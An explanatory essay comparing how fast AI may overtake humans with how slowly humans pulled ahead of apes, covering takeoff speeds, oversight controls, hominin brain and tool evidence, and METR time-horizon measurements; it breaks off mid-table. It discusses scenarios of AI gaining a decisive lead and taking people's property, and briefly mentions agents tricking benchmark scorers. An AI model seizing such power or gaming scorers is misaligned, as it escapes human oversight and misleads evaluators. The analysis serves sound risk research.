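# How fast AI is pulling ahead of humans, compared with how slowly humans pulled ahead of other species

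## The comparison and the two arguments built on it

Chimpanzees and gorillas now depend on human decisions they cannot influence, such as whether to clear a forest or have rangers patrol it. Humans built up their lead over them across hundreds of thousands of years, but artificial intelligence (AI) may gain a comparable lead over humans within years. Some writers conclude that humans will have far less time to protect themselves than the apes had. Others answer that humans, unlike the apes, are themselves building what may overtake them, one version at a time, and can improve their safeguards as they go.

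The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, traces the human lead to fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation, which let people think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. An essay from the radio station WUNC (2014) retells the warning he draws from this: gorillas' survival depends on human goodwill, and humans may one day be in the same position. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* calls this the "gorilla problem". The human rise looks slow only when compared with something like computing, and Bostrom describes it as swift on an evolutionary timescale.

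*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on an online forum, points out that the comparison also rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards still kill them. A reader of the essay adds a passage from David Chapman's *Better without AI*, according to which humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. If Chapman is right, a species can be more intelligent than its neighbours for a very long time before it has great power over them.

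A *capability gap* is a difference in what two parties can do. It may lie in individual ability (how well one member reasons, learns and plans), in accumulated knowledge (what the group has stored and passes on), or in power over the other party. A human child raised by chimpanzees would have human individual ability but very little of humanity's accumulated knowledge or power. A gap is *decisive* when the weaker party can no longer prevent what the stronger one does to it, whatever the stronger one intends. Gorillas face a decisive gap with humans even in a well-guarded reserve, just as they do when poachers hunt them.

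*Adaptation* is any genetic, learned or institutional change that reduces the harm a stronger party can do. *Response time* is how long the weaker party needs to notice a change, work out a defence and put it in place. For example, if software could imitate a customer's voice well enough to fool a bank's telephone check, the bank's response time would run from the first fraud until every branch used a different check. *Controls* are the tests, technical safeguards, oversight, company rules and laws that people use to keep AI systems within limits.

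### Takeoff and its speeds

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to overwhelming influence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists the speeds that Bostrom distinguished:

- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

Bostrom measured the time from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter. If the change takes decades, people can adapt and respond as it happens, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the same chapter. If it takes hours, they can do neither, and the outcome depends entirely on preparations they made beforehand. The summary quotes Bostrom on the fast case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

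He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. His reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once machines reach human level, at first because they would attract money and attention, and later because they would do much of the work themselves. He used "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. If recalcitrance stays level or falls in the meantime, the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance rises and progress accelerates. *Superintelligence 6* disputes this argument. It considers the most controversial step to be the assumption that a high ratio before crossover either produces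 explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is close.

Other writers divide the scale differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and slow for them. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow as long as world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI risk, says that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries, so "gradual" in this literature usually means over a few years.

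A last term is *continuous progress*, which means progress without large jumps above the earlier trend. It may still be very fast.

### The short-window argument

1. The gap between humans and other apes opened over hundreds of thousands of years.
2. The gap between AI and humans may open in years.
3. A weaker party is safe only if it adapts before the gap is decisive.
4. Humans adapt too slowly to manage that in years.

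AI may therefore gain a decisive lead over humans before they have adapted to it. This conclusion follows from the other three premises without the history of the apes. The history gives a sense of scale, but it fits the argument a little awkwardly, since the apes had a long time to adapt and became dependent on humans anyway.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that humans adapt too slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, defends a version of this claim, which it calls "asymmetric acceleration". If every historical process sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. But human thought, learning and discussion are hard to speed up, and many institutions run on rigid schedules. In the paper's thought experiment, technology changes just as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour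 and forty minutes a day.

The same paper also considers what would have happened if the century's events had unfolded ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The paper is about technology in general and treats an AI takeover as one danger among several. It does not claim that faster progress is worse overall. It says AI advisers might help people decide, but human brains and institutional schedules will probably remain the bottleneck.

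### The argument from developing controls

1. The gap between AI and humans opens in steps.
2. Each step shows people which controls they need.
3. People can upgrade the controls before the next step.
4. Humans build the systems and can set the pace.

If all this is true, people can strengthen their controls on AI as the gap in ability widens, and AI need never gain a decisive advantage in power, even if that gap becomes very large. Apes had no such option, because they didn't design humans and had no say in when humans would next improve.

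OpenAI has argued along these lines for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, and that it lets society and AI "co-evolve". The term is an analogy with biology, where coevolution means that two parties, such as predators and prey, change in response to each other over repeated rounds. OpenAI also wants to release weaker versions first, so that people have more than one chance to get things right.

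OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment. It initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, with more caution than the model's apparent abilities warranted. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

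Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to expect people to learn more from the later steps than from the earlier ones. Nobody knows yet what form advanced AI will take, so specific safety work done today may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, there would be a period when researchers understood the threat much better and could fit their work to it. Public concern would also spread, and the amount of safety work would grow with it, perhaps to hundreds of times the previous total.

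OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example of a step that exposed missing controls and led to an upgrade. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. They paused access, built new tests, added monitoring over the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own conduct.

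*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) calls for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed so that safety can keep up. It gives the example of the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests.

### Fast and gradual at once

AI progress can be both fast and gradual, so the two arguments need not conflict on this point. "Fast" means that the whole change takes little time, and "gradual" means that it comes without jumps. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, it rises without jumps, but a law that takes three years to draft and pass will come into force when systems score 64 times higher than the ones it was written for. A capability could also change slowly but abruptly, standing still for forty years and then leaping overnight.

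The arguments also measure response time against different intervals. Write *W* for the time left until the gap would become decisive, *s* for the time between one step and the next, and *r* for the response time of some particular control. The short-window argument compares *r* with *W*. The argument from developing controls compares *r* with *s*, which is a stricter standard, since the window contains many steps. With invented figures, let *W* be five years and *s* six months:

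- A company's monitoring software takes two months to upgrade (*r* < *s*). It is up to date before the next system appears.
- A national law takes two years (*s* < *r* < *W*). It arrives inside the window, but it suits the systems of four steps earlier.
- A treaty takes eight years (*r* > *W*). It misses the window altogether.

On these numbers, the argument from developing controls holds for the software, and the short-window argument holds for the treaty. The law is harder to judge, because whether it helps depends on how much changes in four steps and on what happens while the law lags behind. If people can set the pace, they can lengthen both *s* and *W*, and all three controls look more promising.

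*s* need not stay constant, either. OpenAI says a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, but in the same document it expects the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it starts slowly. Steps would then come closer together just as more depended on each one. Later OpenAI statements are similarly mixed. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought. In one, AI resembles earlier technologies, society has a chance to adapt, and conventional policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has not seen before, and people should not expect typical regulation to do much. A September 2026 essay from OpenAI expresses concern that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and says the company will withhold further scaling as needed.

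Some writers accept a gradual path and still expect it to end badly. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines AI systems so fast that humans seem to them to move as slowly as plants, and argues that such systems would find it hard not to take people's property. A contributor to *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* observes that even a very gradual loss of control, if it keeps compounding, eventually leaves humans no longer fully in charge.

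### Which premises are factual and which conceptual

Most of the eight premises are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle. How long humans took to pull ahead of other species is a question for archaeology and biology, once it is clear which kind of gap is meant. Whether AI may overtake humans within years, and whether it does so in steps, are questions for measurement and forecasting. How fast people adapt in general, and whether they can upgrade controls between one AI system and the next, can be checked against the track record of institutions.

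The premise that a weaker party is safe only if it adapts before the gap is decisive nearly follows from the definitions, since after that point the weaker party can no longer prevent anything. The exception is a party protected by someone else's goodwill, as some gorillas are for now, so the premise holds only if "safe" means safe by one's own efforts. Humans might be able to build goodwill into an AI system, which no gorilla could do to a human, and technical safeguards of that kind count as controls.

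The premise that each step shows people which controls they need rests partly on what developers have found so far. It also assumes that the next system will resemble the current one in the respects that matter for safety, and deciding which respects those are is a conceptual question. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, confidence in this kind of learning depends on whether the dangers of a superhuman AI are analogous to those of, say, an AI with twice human capabilities. The essay also suggests that when capabilities grow slowly, researchers are more likely to take each small step without carefully evaluating the risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to the whole approach in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, arguing that anyone who sees a decent chance of human extinction should wait until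 they know how to avoid it rather than figure things out along the way.

The other mixed premise is that humans can set the pace, and whether it holds depends largely on what "can" means. No physical law forces a company to train its next model. Whether any one company or government would hold back while its rivals carried on is a factual question, and Altman and Pachocki concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

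## What the human lead consists of, and how long each part took

The short-window argument starts from the claim that humans pulled ahead of other apes over hundreds of thousands of years. Whether that is right depends on which lead is meant. Larger brains evolved over millions of years. Knowledge built up across generations over hundreds of thousands of years, if stone tools are a fair guide. Most human power over other species is less than a hundred thousand years old, and much of it dates from the last few centuries.

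Humans today hold all three leads, but the evidence for each is different. Evidence of individual ability comes from fossil skulls, evidence of accumulated knowledge from tools, and evidence of power from the spread of people, farms and factories.

### Individual ability: seven million years of brain growth

Researchers measure the inside of fossil skulls because they cannot test how well an extinct species reasoned. The earliest hominins (members of the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line) had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The average chimpanzee brain today is slightly larger, at 405 ml. *Homo sapiens* of the late ice age averaged 1,499 ml, so brain volume grew about fourfold in some seven million years.

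It did not grow steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years. He sorted the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years and tested stretches of the series against random change. A stretch counts as growth if brain size moved in one direction more consistently than chance would predict, and as a standstill if it moved less than chance would predict. He found four phases:

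- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: little change
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth
- 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago: little change
- 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago: growth

The boundaries are imprecise, since some periods that begin 1.1 million years ago pass the test for growth, while others that end as late as 400,000 years ago pass the test for a standstill.

The last phase alone would fit the phrase "hundreds of thousands of years". But skulls from Zhoukoudian in China, about 770,000 years old, have an average brain volume of 1,046 ml, so more than half of the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and modern humans existed before that phase began. Human brains have also shrunk since the ice age, to an average of 1,330 ml in the sample that Tattersall and his co-authors cite, so humans gained most of their power over other species while their brains were getting smaller.

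In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped when a new species appeared. They used 285 skull measurements, with estimates of age and body mass, and separated changes within species from differences between them. Because the ages, body masses and family tree are uncertain, they repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within species and grew faster in species that lived later, with the fastest growth in Neanderthals.

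Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that growth accelerated. They compared hominins with other primates and identified two shifts in the relation between brain and body size, one when hominins split from other primates and one when humans and Neanderthals split from other hominins.

Tattersall and colleagues object that the smooth curve of brain size in textbooks comes from averaging over many species and lumping too many fossils together. East African skulls show no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which appeared by about 600,000 years ago, then had an average braincase volume of 1,227 ml. They think most increases coincide with the arrival of a new species, and that brains grew independently in at least three lineages, in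 East Asia, Europe and Africa. They allow one possible exception on Java, where the average for *Homo erectus* rises from 917 ml at the early site of Sangiran to 1,148 ml at the late site of Ngandong, though the Ngandong people may have been a separate species.

This conflicts less with Gingerich than it first appears to. He also finds a long standstill before the last burst, and because he pools the whole lineage, his phases don't show whether brains grew within species or between them. It does conflict with Püschel and colleagues, and that dispute depends partly on which skull belongs to which species. If researchers mistake two successive species for one, a jump between them will look like growth within a single species. Püschel and his co-authors reran their models with alternative classifications and got much the same answer, which is reassuring, though only for the classifications they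 tried. For a comparison with AI, the length of the process matters more than this dispute, and on either account it took far longer than a few hundred thousand years.

Brain volume is a rough guide to ability. Some australopiths, small-brained hominins that lived before and alongside the first members of *Homo*, began making stone tools without a matching increase in brain size. Tattersall and his co-authors think the most important mental change also came without brain growth. The skeleton of *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, but they date symbolic thought, the habit of breaking the world into mental symbols and recombining them, to around 100,000 years ago, and suggest that the invention of language triggered it. They infer the date from artefacts, since skulls can't show it. They argue that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue, which would explain why brains later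 shrank. If they are right, a large part of the gap in individual ability opened late, and perhaps quickly, in brains that had long been capable of symbolic thought.

### Accumulated knowledge: what stone tools can date

Many animals have culture in the broad sense of behaviour they learn from one another. *Cumulative culture* is the narrower case of knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this accumulation as a "ratchet effect".

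Hominins used tools long before the first sign of a ratchet. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* dates the earliest evidence of sharp-edged tools to 3.3 million years ago, which researchers still debate, and more conclusive evidence to about 2.6 million years ago. The ancestor humans share with chimpanzees probably used tools too, but most tools living primates use are made of wood, leaves or grass, which rarely survive.

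Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated stone tools were to make in order to find out when knowledge began to accumulate. They counted the steps needed to make each tool. Scientific American gives two examples from their data: a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps, while a blade made in Finland around 10,000 years ago took 19.

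A count of steps means little without knowing how many a toolmaker could manage with no inherited knowledge. Paige and Perreault estimated this from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, from experiments in which inexperienced people struck flakes off stones, and from flaking at random. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), these baselines ran from one to six steps. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* adds that the archaeological sample contained 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. The two accounts together give this progression:

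- 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago: two to four steps, within the baselines
- 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago: four to seven steps, overlapping the baselines and slightly exceeding them
- after about 600,000 years ago: five to 18 steps (Scientific American's count for the Finnish blade is one higher)

Paige and Perreault conclude from this that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses separate evidence to place the earliest cumulative culture in a similar period, between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. People were then making tools that experiments with modern volunteers suggest are very hard to learn to make alone or just by watching. These included stone-tipped spears, whose makers had to prepare several parts and glue them together.

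The date of 600,000 years ago depends on what one counts as the beginning of cumulative culture. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), the dissertation that preceded the study, compared 1,197 collections of stone tools with similar baselines. By about 1.8 million years ago, some tools exceeded the baselines, which Paige took to mean that hominins already relied on culture to maintain their techniques. The faster accumulation came later, most probably within the last million years. Dating cumulative culture from the first tools above the baseline therefore gives a figure about three times as old as dating it from the later surge.

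Older sites are also less likely to be preserved, which could make a steady rise look like a late surge. When Paige allowed for this, the best-supported dates still fell within the last million years, but the 90% range for the toolmaking data ran from the present to 3.39 million years ago. Wooden tools are a more obvious gap in the record. The oldest known wooden spears, about 500,000 years old, come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, and similar spears could have existed much earlier in Africa and rotted away.

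Other researchers question whether counting steps is the right way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines complexity by how closely the elements of a technique depend on one another. By this definition, late Acheulean flaking is more complex than the older Oldowan flaking mainly because it has six nested levels of action instead of four, and the number of elements is secondary. *Complexity and technological evolution* disputes the evidence that accumulating knowledge makes technology more complex. New devices may descend from old ones without being more complicated. If so, hominins might have been accumulating knowledge long before making their tools took many steps.

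It is also unclear how much hominins passed on in the early period. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread stone-tool tradition, and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins lost the knowledge of toolmaking and had to start again. This does not prove that anyone copied the technique, because hominins who kept reinventing a simple flake would leave much the same record. Flakes can be so simple that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil produce sharp-edged ones by accident while cracking nuts, as *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) shows. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (Tennie, Snyder and Planer, 2025) also argues that the costs of toolmaking do not show that early toolmakers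 must have copied one another.

A reasonable date for when cumulative culture becomes hard to deny is 600,000 years ago, though it may have begun much earlier.

### Power over other species

Power is harder to date than brain size or tool complexity because it is always power over something in particular. Several hundred thousand years ago, hominins with spears had some power over the animals they hunted, but they did not have a decisive lead, because those species could lose individuals to hunters and still survive.

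Tattersall and colleagues argue that language and symbolic thought allowed *Homo sapiens* to spread rapidly within and beyond Africa and to outcompete all other hominins. They date this to within roughly the last 100,000 years. Neanderthals disappeared after about 40,000 years ago. Many large animals also vanished from lands that people had newly reached, although researchers disagree about how far people were responsible.

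Farming came much later. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the online essay that questions the comparison with apes, dates the first farming to about 12,000 years ago, the first known city to 9,000 and writing to 5,000. These round figures have no sources, but they are precise enough to show the order of magnitude. Farming fed more people on the same land, and those people replaced forest and grassland with fields.

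Industry began even more recently, about 250 years ago. David Chapman, in a passage another reader quotes there, argues that the increase in human power since the industrial revolution was almost certainly not caused by greater innate intelligence. The timing supports him, because about ten generations is very little time for brains to evolve.

| Kind of gap | Milestone | Approximate date | Source |
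|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ability | First hominins, with brains of around 350 ml | 7 million years ago | Tattersall and colleagues |
| Individual ability | First phase of brain growth | 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | Gingerich |
| Individual ability | Second phase of brain growth | 700,000 to 10,000 years ago | Gingerich |
| Individual ability | Symbolic thought | 100,000 years ago | Tattersall and colleagues |
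| Accumulated knowledge | First tools above the no-culture baseline | 1.8 million years ago | Paige |
| Accumulated knowledge | Rapid rise in tool complexity | 600,000 years ago | Paige and Perreault |
| Power | Spread of *Homo sapiens* beyond Africa | within the last 100,000 years | Tattersall and colleagues |
| Power | Farming | 12,000 years ago | Reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* |
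| Power | Industry | 250 years ago | Conventional date |

The gorilla problem concerns power, so the most relevant dates are those when humans gained it. A group of hunters could kill a gorilla with spears, but controlling whether gorillas survive as a species takes roads, guns, and enough people to clear the forest. Humans have had all of these together for perhaps a few centuries. That is still long compared with the years in which AI might overtake humans, but it is about a thousand times shorter than "hundreds of thousands of years". Gorillas live for decades, so it spans only a handful of their lifetimes.

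### Cases that test the definitions

Neanderthals died out even though their brains averaged 1,415 ml, larger than those of people today, and Paige found no qualitative difference between their stone tools and those of *Homo sapiens* in complexity or variety. Tattersall and his co-authors would say that the two species thought differently despite having brains of the same size. Paige takes the similarity in tools as a sign that both inherited a similar capacity for culture from a common ancestor. If Paige is right, the outcome must have depended on something that skulls and stone tools don't show well, such as population size, disease or luck. Either way, brain size and stone tools, the two most common measures of the human lead, would not have predicted which species survived.

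A wide gap in brain size between hominins evidently did not turn into a decisive gap in power very quickly. *Homo naledi*, a small hominin from southern Africa, was alive around 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 560 ml, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Skulls of about the same age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco measure 1,375 and 1,467 ml. Gingerich treats *naledi* as an outlier from the line that led to modern humans, which is fair if the aim is to trace that line, but the species still matters here because much larger-brained hominins had lived on the same continent for hundreds of thousands of years without driving it out. At least one of them lived in the same region. A skull from Florisbad in South Africa, about 260,000 years old, held somewhere between 1,280 and 1,450 ml.

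One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claims that a modern human who grew up without culture would behave no more intelligently than a chimpanzee, and concludes that the individual intelligence of the two species is virtually the same. The reader gives no evidence for the claim, and the conclusion would not follow even if it were true. A child who never hears a language will not speak one, but would have learned to speak with an ordinary upbringing, whereas no upbringing teaches a chimpanzee to speak. Individual ability therefore has to mean what someone can do *or learn* given suitable teaching. If it meant only what someone can already do, it would include knowledge that the group has stored.

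People can easily underestimate how much knowledge a group has stored. Another reader cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived comfortably. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but didn't know how to find and prepare the food there. The reader also points out that most people can learn arithmetic, though very few would have invented Arabic numerals.

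Chimpanzees present the opposite difficulty, because their greater individual ability does not protect them from leopards. The essay reports no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. Without claiming expertise, it tentatively suggests that what matters is some threshold that humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. Readers propose several candidates, including making weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, building shelters and storing food, and passing knowledge from one generation to the next. Each of these lets an animal turn individual ability into power. Without one, a clever animal uses its advantage to find food and manage its own group, but is still vulnerable to a strong predator at night.

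One reader uses game theory to argue that intelligence is not always an advantage, even in a direct contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve will beat a cleverer driver who can, although intelligence may help a driver think of removing the steering wheel so that they can't swerve.

### Whether the lead is mainly cultural

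In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the essayist Magnus Vinding grants that humans do better than chimpanzees on many mental tasks, but notes that chimpanzees have the better working memory. He argues that the two species differ today because humans have symbolic language and a technology that each generation improves. Both are products of groups, and humans gained most of these advantages between early humans and the present day, long after the human line had split from the chimpanzee line. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics as people today, but they had nobody to teach it to them.

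The dates largely support him on timing. If the species is 230,000 years old and farming is 12,000 years old, humans have spent about 95% of their existence without farming. A difference in brains alone would not explain the delay.

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, show how culture could surge without any change in the brain. In their model a population occasionally makes a major invention, which opens the way to a set of related tools. People also lose tools by chance. In time the gains and losses balance, and the number of tools settles around a stable level. In the simplest version, with *N* for the size of the population:

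number of tools at balance ∝ *N*² × rate of major inventions / rate of loss

A few inventions change the terms of this formula. Farming can increase the population, and a population 50% larger would eventually have 2.25 times as many tools. Writing can reduce the rate of loss, and halving that rate would double the number of tools. After such an invention, the toolkit grows rapidly to its new level, which an archaeologist would see as a sudden burst after a long calm. Since people's brains stay the same throughout the model, it shows that such a burst does not require new brains. It does not show whether new brains contributed to any particular burst, such as the surge 600,000 years ago.

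The natural reply to Vinding is that culture itself needed changed brains. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans since the split, but their culture has not started to accumulate in the same way. Vinding partly agrees, calling the human brain by far the most cultural brain of all. In Paige's account of how the change might have happened, early hominins came to depend on food that was hard to get without tools, such as marrow and meat. This favoured individuals with longer childhoods, larger brains and more dexterous hands, who could learn harder techniques that gave access to still better food.

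If that is right, brains and culture should have grown together, and to some extent they did. Gingerich's last phase of brain growth starts around 700,000 years ago, and tool complexity rises sharply from around 600,000 years ago. Püschel and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both note that the brain's accelerating growth is what one would expect from such a feedback loop.

One might also expect it if something else was driving both. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that social life within the hominin line explains the growth, partly because the growth was so irregular and happened separately in several lineages. They look instead for a cause that acted across very different periods and environments, but say they do not know what it was. The blurry boundaries of Gingerich's phases and the wide range of dates for the tools make it even harder to tell which came first.

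The reply shows that Vinding's cultural lead had biological preconditions, but not that the lead lies in individual brains. Once those preconditions existed, most of what humans can now do to other species came from accumulated knowledge and larger numbers. After a very long delay, the slow change in ability made a much faster change in power possible.

Vinding extends the argument to AI, and thinks it misleading to say that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He calls going from no conceptual understanding to some, or from no cumulative technology to some, a "zero-to-one" difference, which can happen only once. Humans already have physics, economics and game theory, and can use them to reason about minds far more capable than their own. An AI could improve on this knowledge but could not repeat that first step.

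This is a good reason to doubt that AI would be as incomprehensible to humans as human politics is to a chimpanzee. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could gain a decisive lead, because people can understand a stronger party quite well and still be unable to stop it. The stronger party also does not need a new kind of ability. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. Such a person would have the same brain as everyone else and could learn whatever they know, but would probably be overwhelmed by the changes after a few waking days.

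## How fast AI is gaining on humans and passing them

Humans lead chimpanzees in almost everything that matters to the gorilla problem. The gap between humans and AI varies more from task to task. As of November 2026, AI systems are ahead of nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but behind competent employees at a good deal of ordinary office work. AI is therefore catching up with humans on some tasks and extending its lead on others.

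### Where AI leads and where it trails

Mathematics is the most likely place to find AI ahead of humans. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000. The result is extraordinary, and this account of it comes from a single commentator. Even if the proof holds, a mathematician and an AI produced it together, so it doesn't show what the AI can do alone.

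OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says it surpasses the best humans in some domains. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds it bad at working out what the user wanted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested it and five other models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

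Even within one company, AI performance varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) complete research tasks without help. It puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. People presumably fail at some of these tasks too, so the figures don't show exactly where agents are ahead, but the threefold spread suggests that agents don't have a single level of ability across tasks.

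Whether AI or people do better at a task can depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, very roughly, that people in the contest spend $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older ones achieved no real speedup. The break-even budget, above which people are better value than the AI, ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models.

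Most of these measurements reflect individual ability, but they also reflect knowledge accumulated by humans, because models have learned from much of what humans have written. Mathematical proofs and research tasks offer some evidence on whether AI adds to that knowledge. None of the measurements shows how much power an AI system has. A system that can do a month's work may control no money or machines, and people could put a much weaker one in charge of something important.

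### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of how fast AI ability is growing. METR staff including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed it as a way to express what AI can do in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, as timed on skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

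1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times and a program scores the result. Staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

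The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The choice of 50% matters a lot. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports an early result in which GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, about 5.5 times shorter. Since the curve is symmetrical, GPT-5 should also succeed 20% of the time on tasks 5.5 times longer than its 50% horizon, or about twelve and a half hours.

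Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run by itself. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

The human times in this comparison also need care. METR's contractors start each task with little background knowledge, as a new employee would, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert familiar with the project would need. In the previous section's terms, the test compares AI with able individuals who lack much of the knowledge their colleagues would have passed on. A reviewer at emptysqua.re points to a bias that probably makes the times too short, because people had an eight-hour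 limit and METR counted only the times of those who finished, which leaves out the slowest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is tiny and drawn from METR's own circle. This criticism is a good reason to distrust the absolute times, but it casts less doubt on the trend, because every model is tested on the same tasks and compared with the same human times.

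### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last two come from later additions to METR's chart. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
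| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
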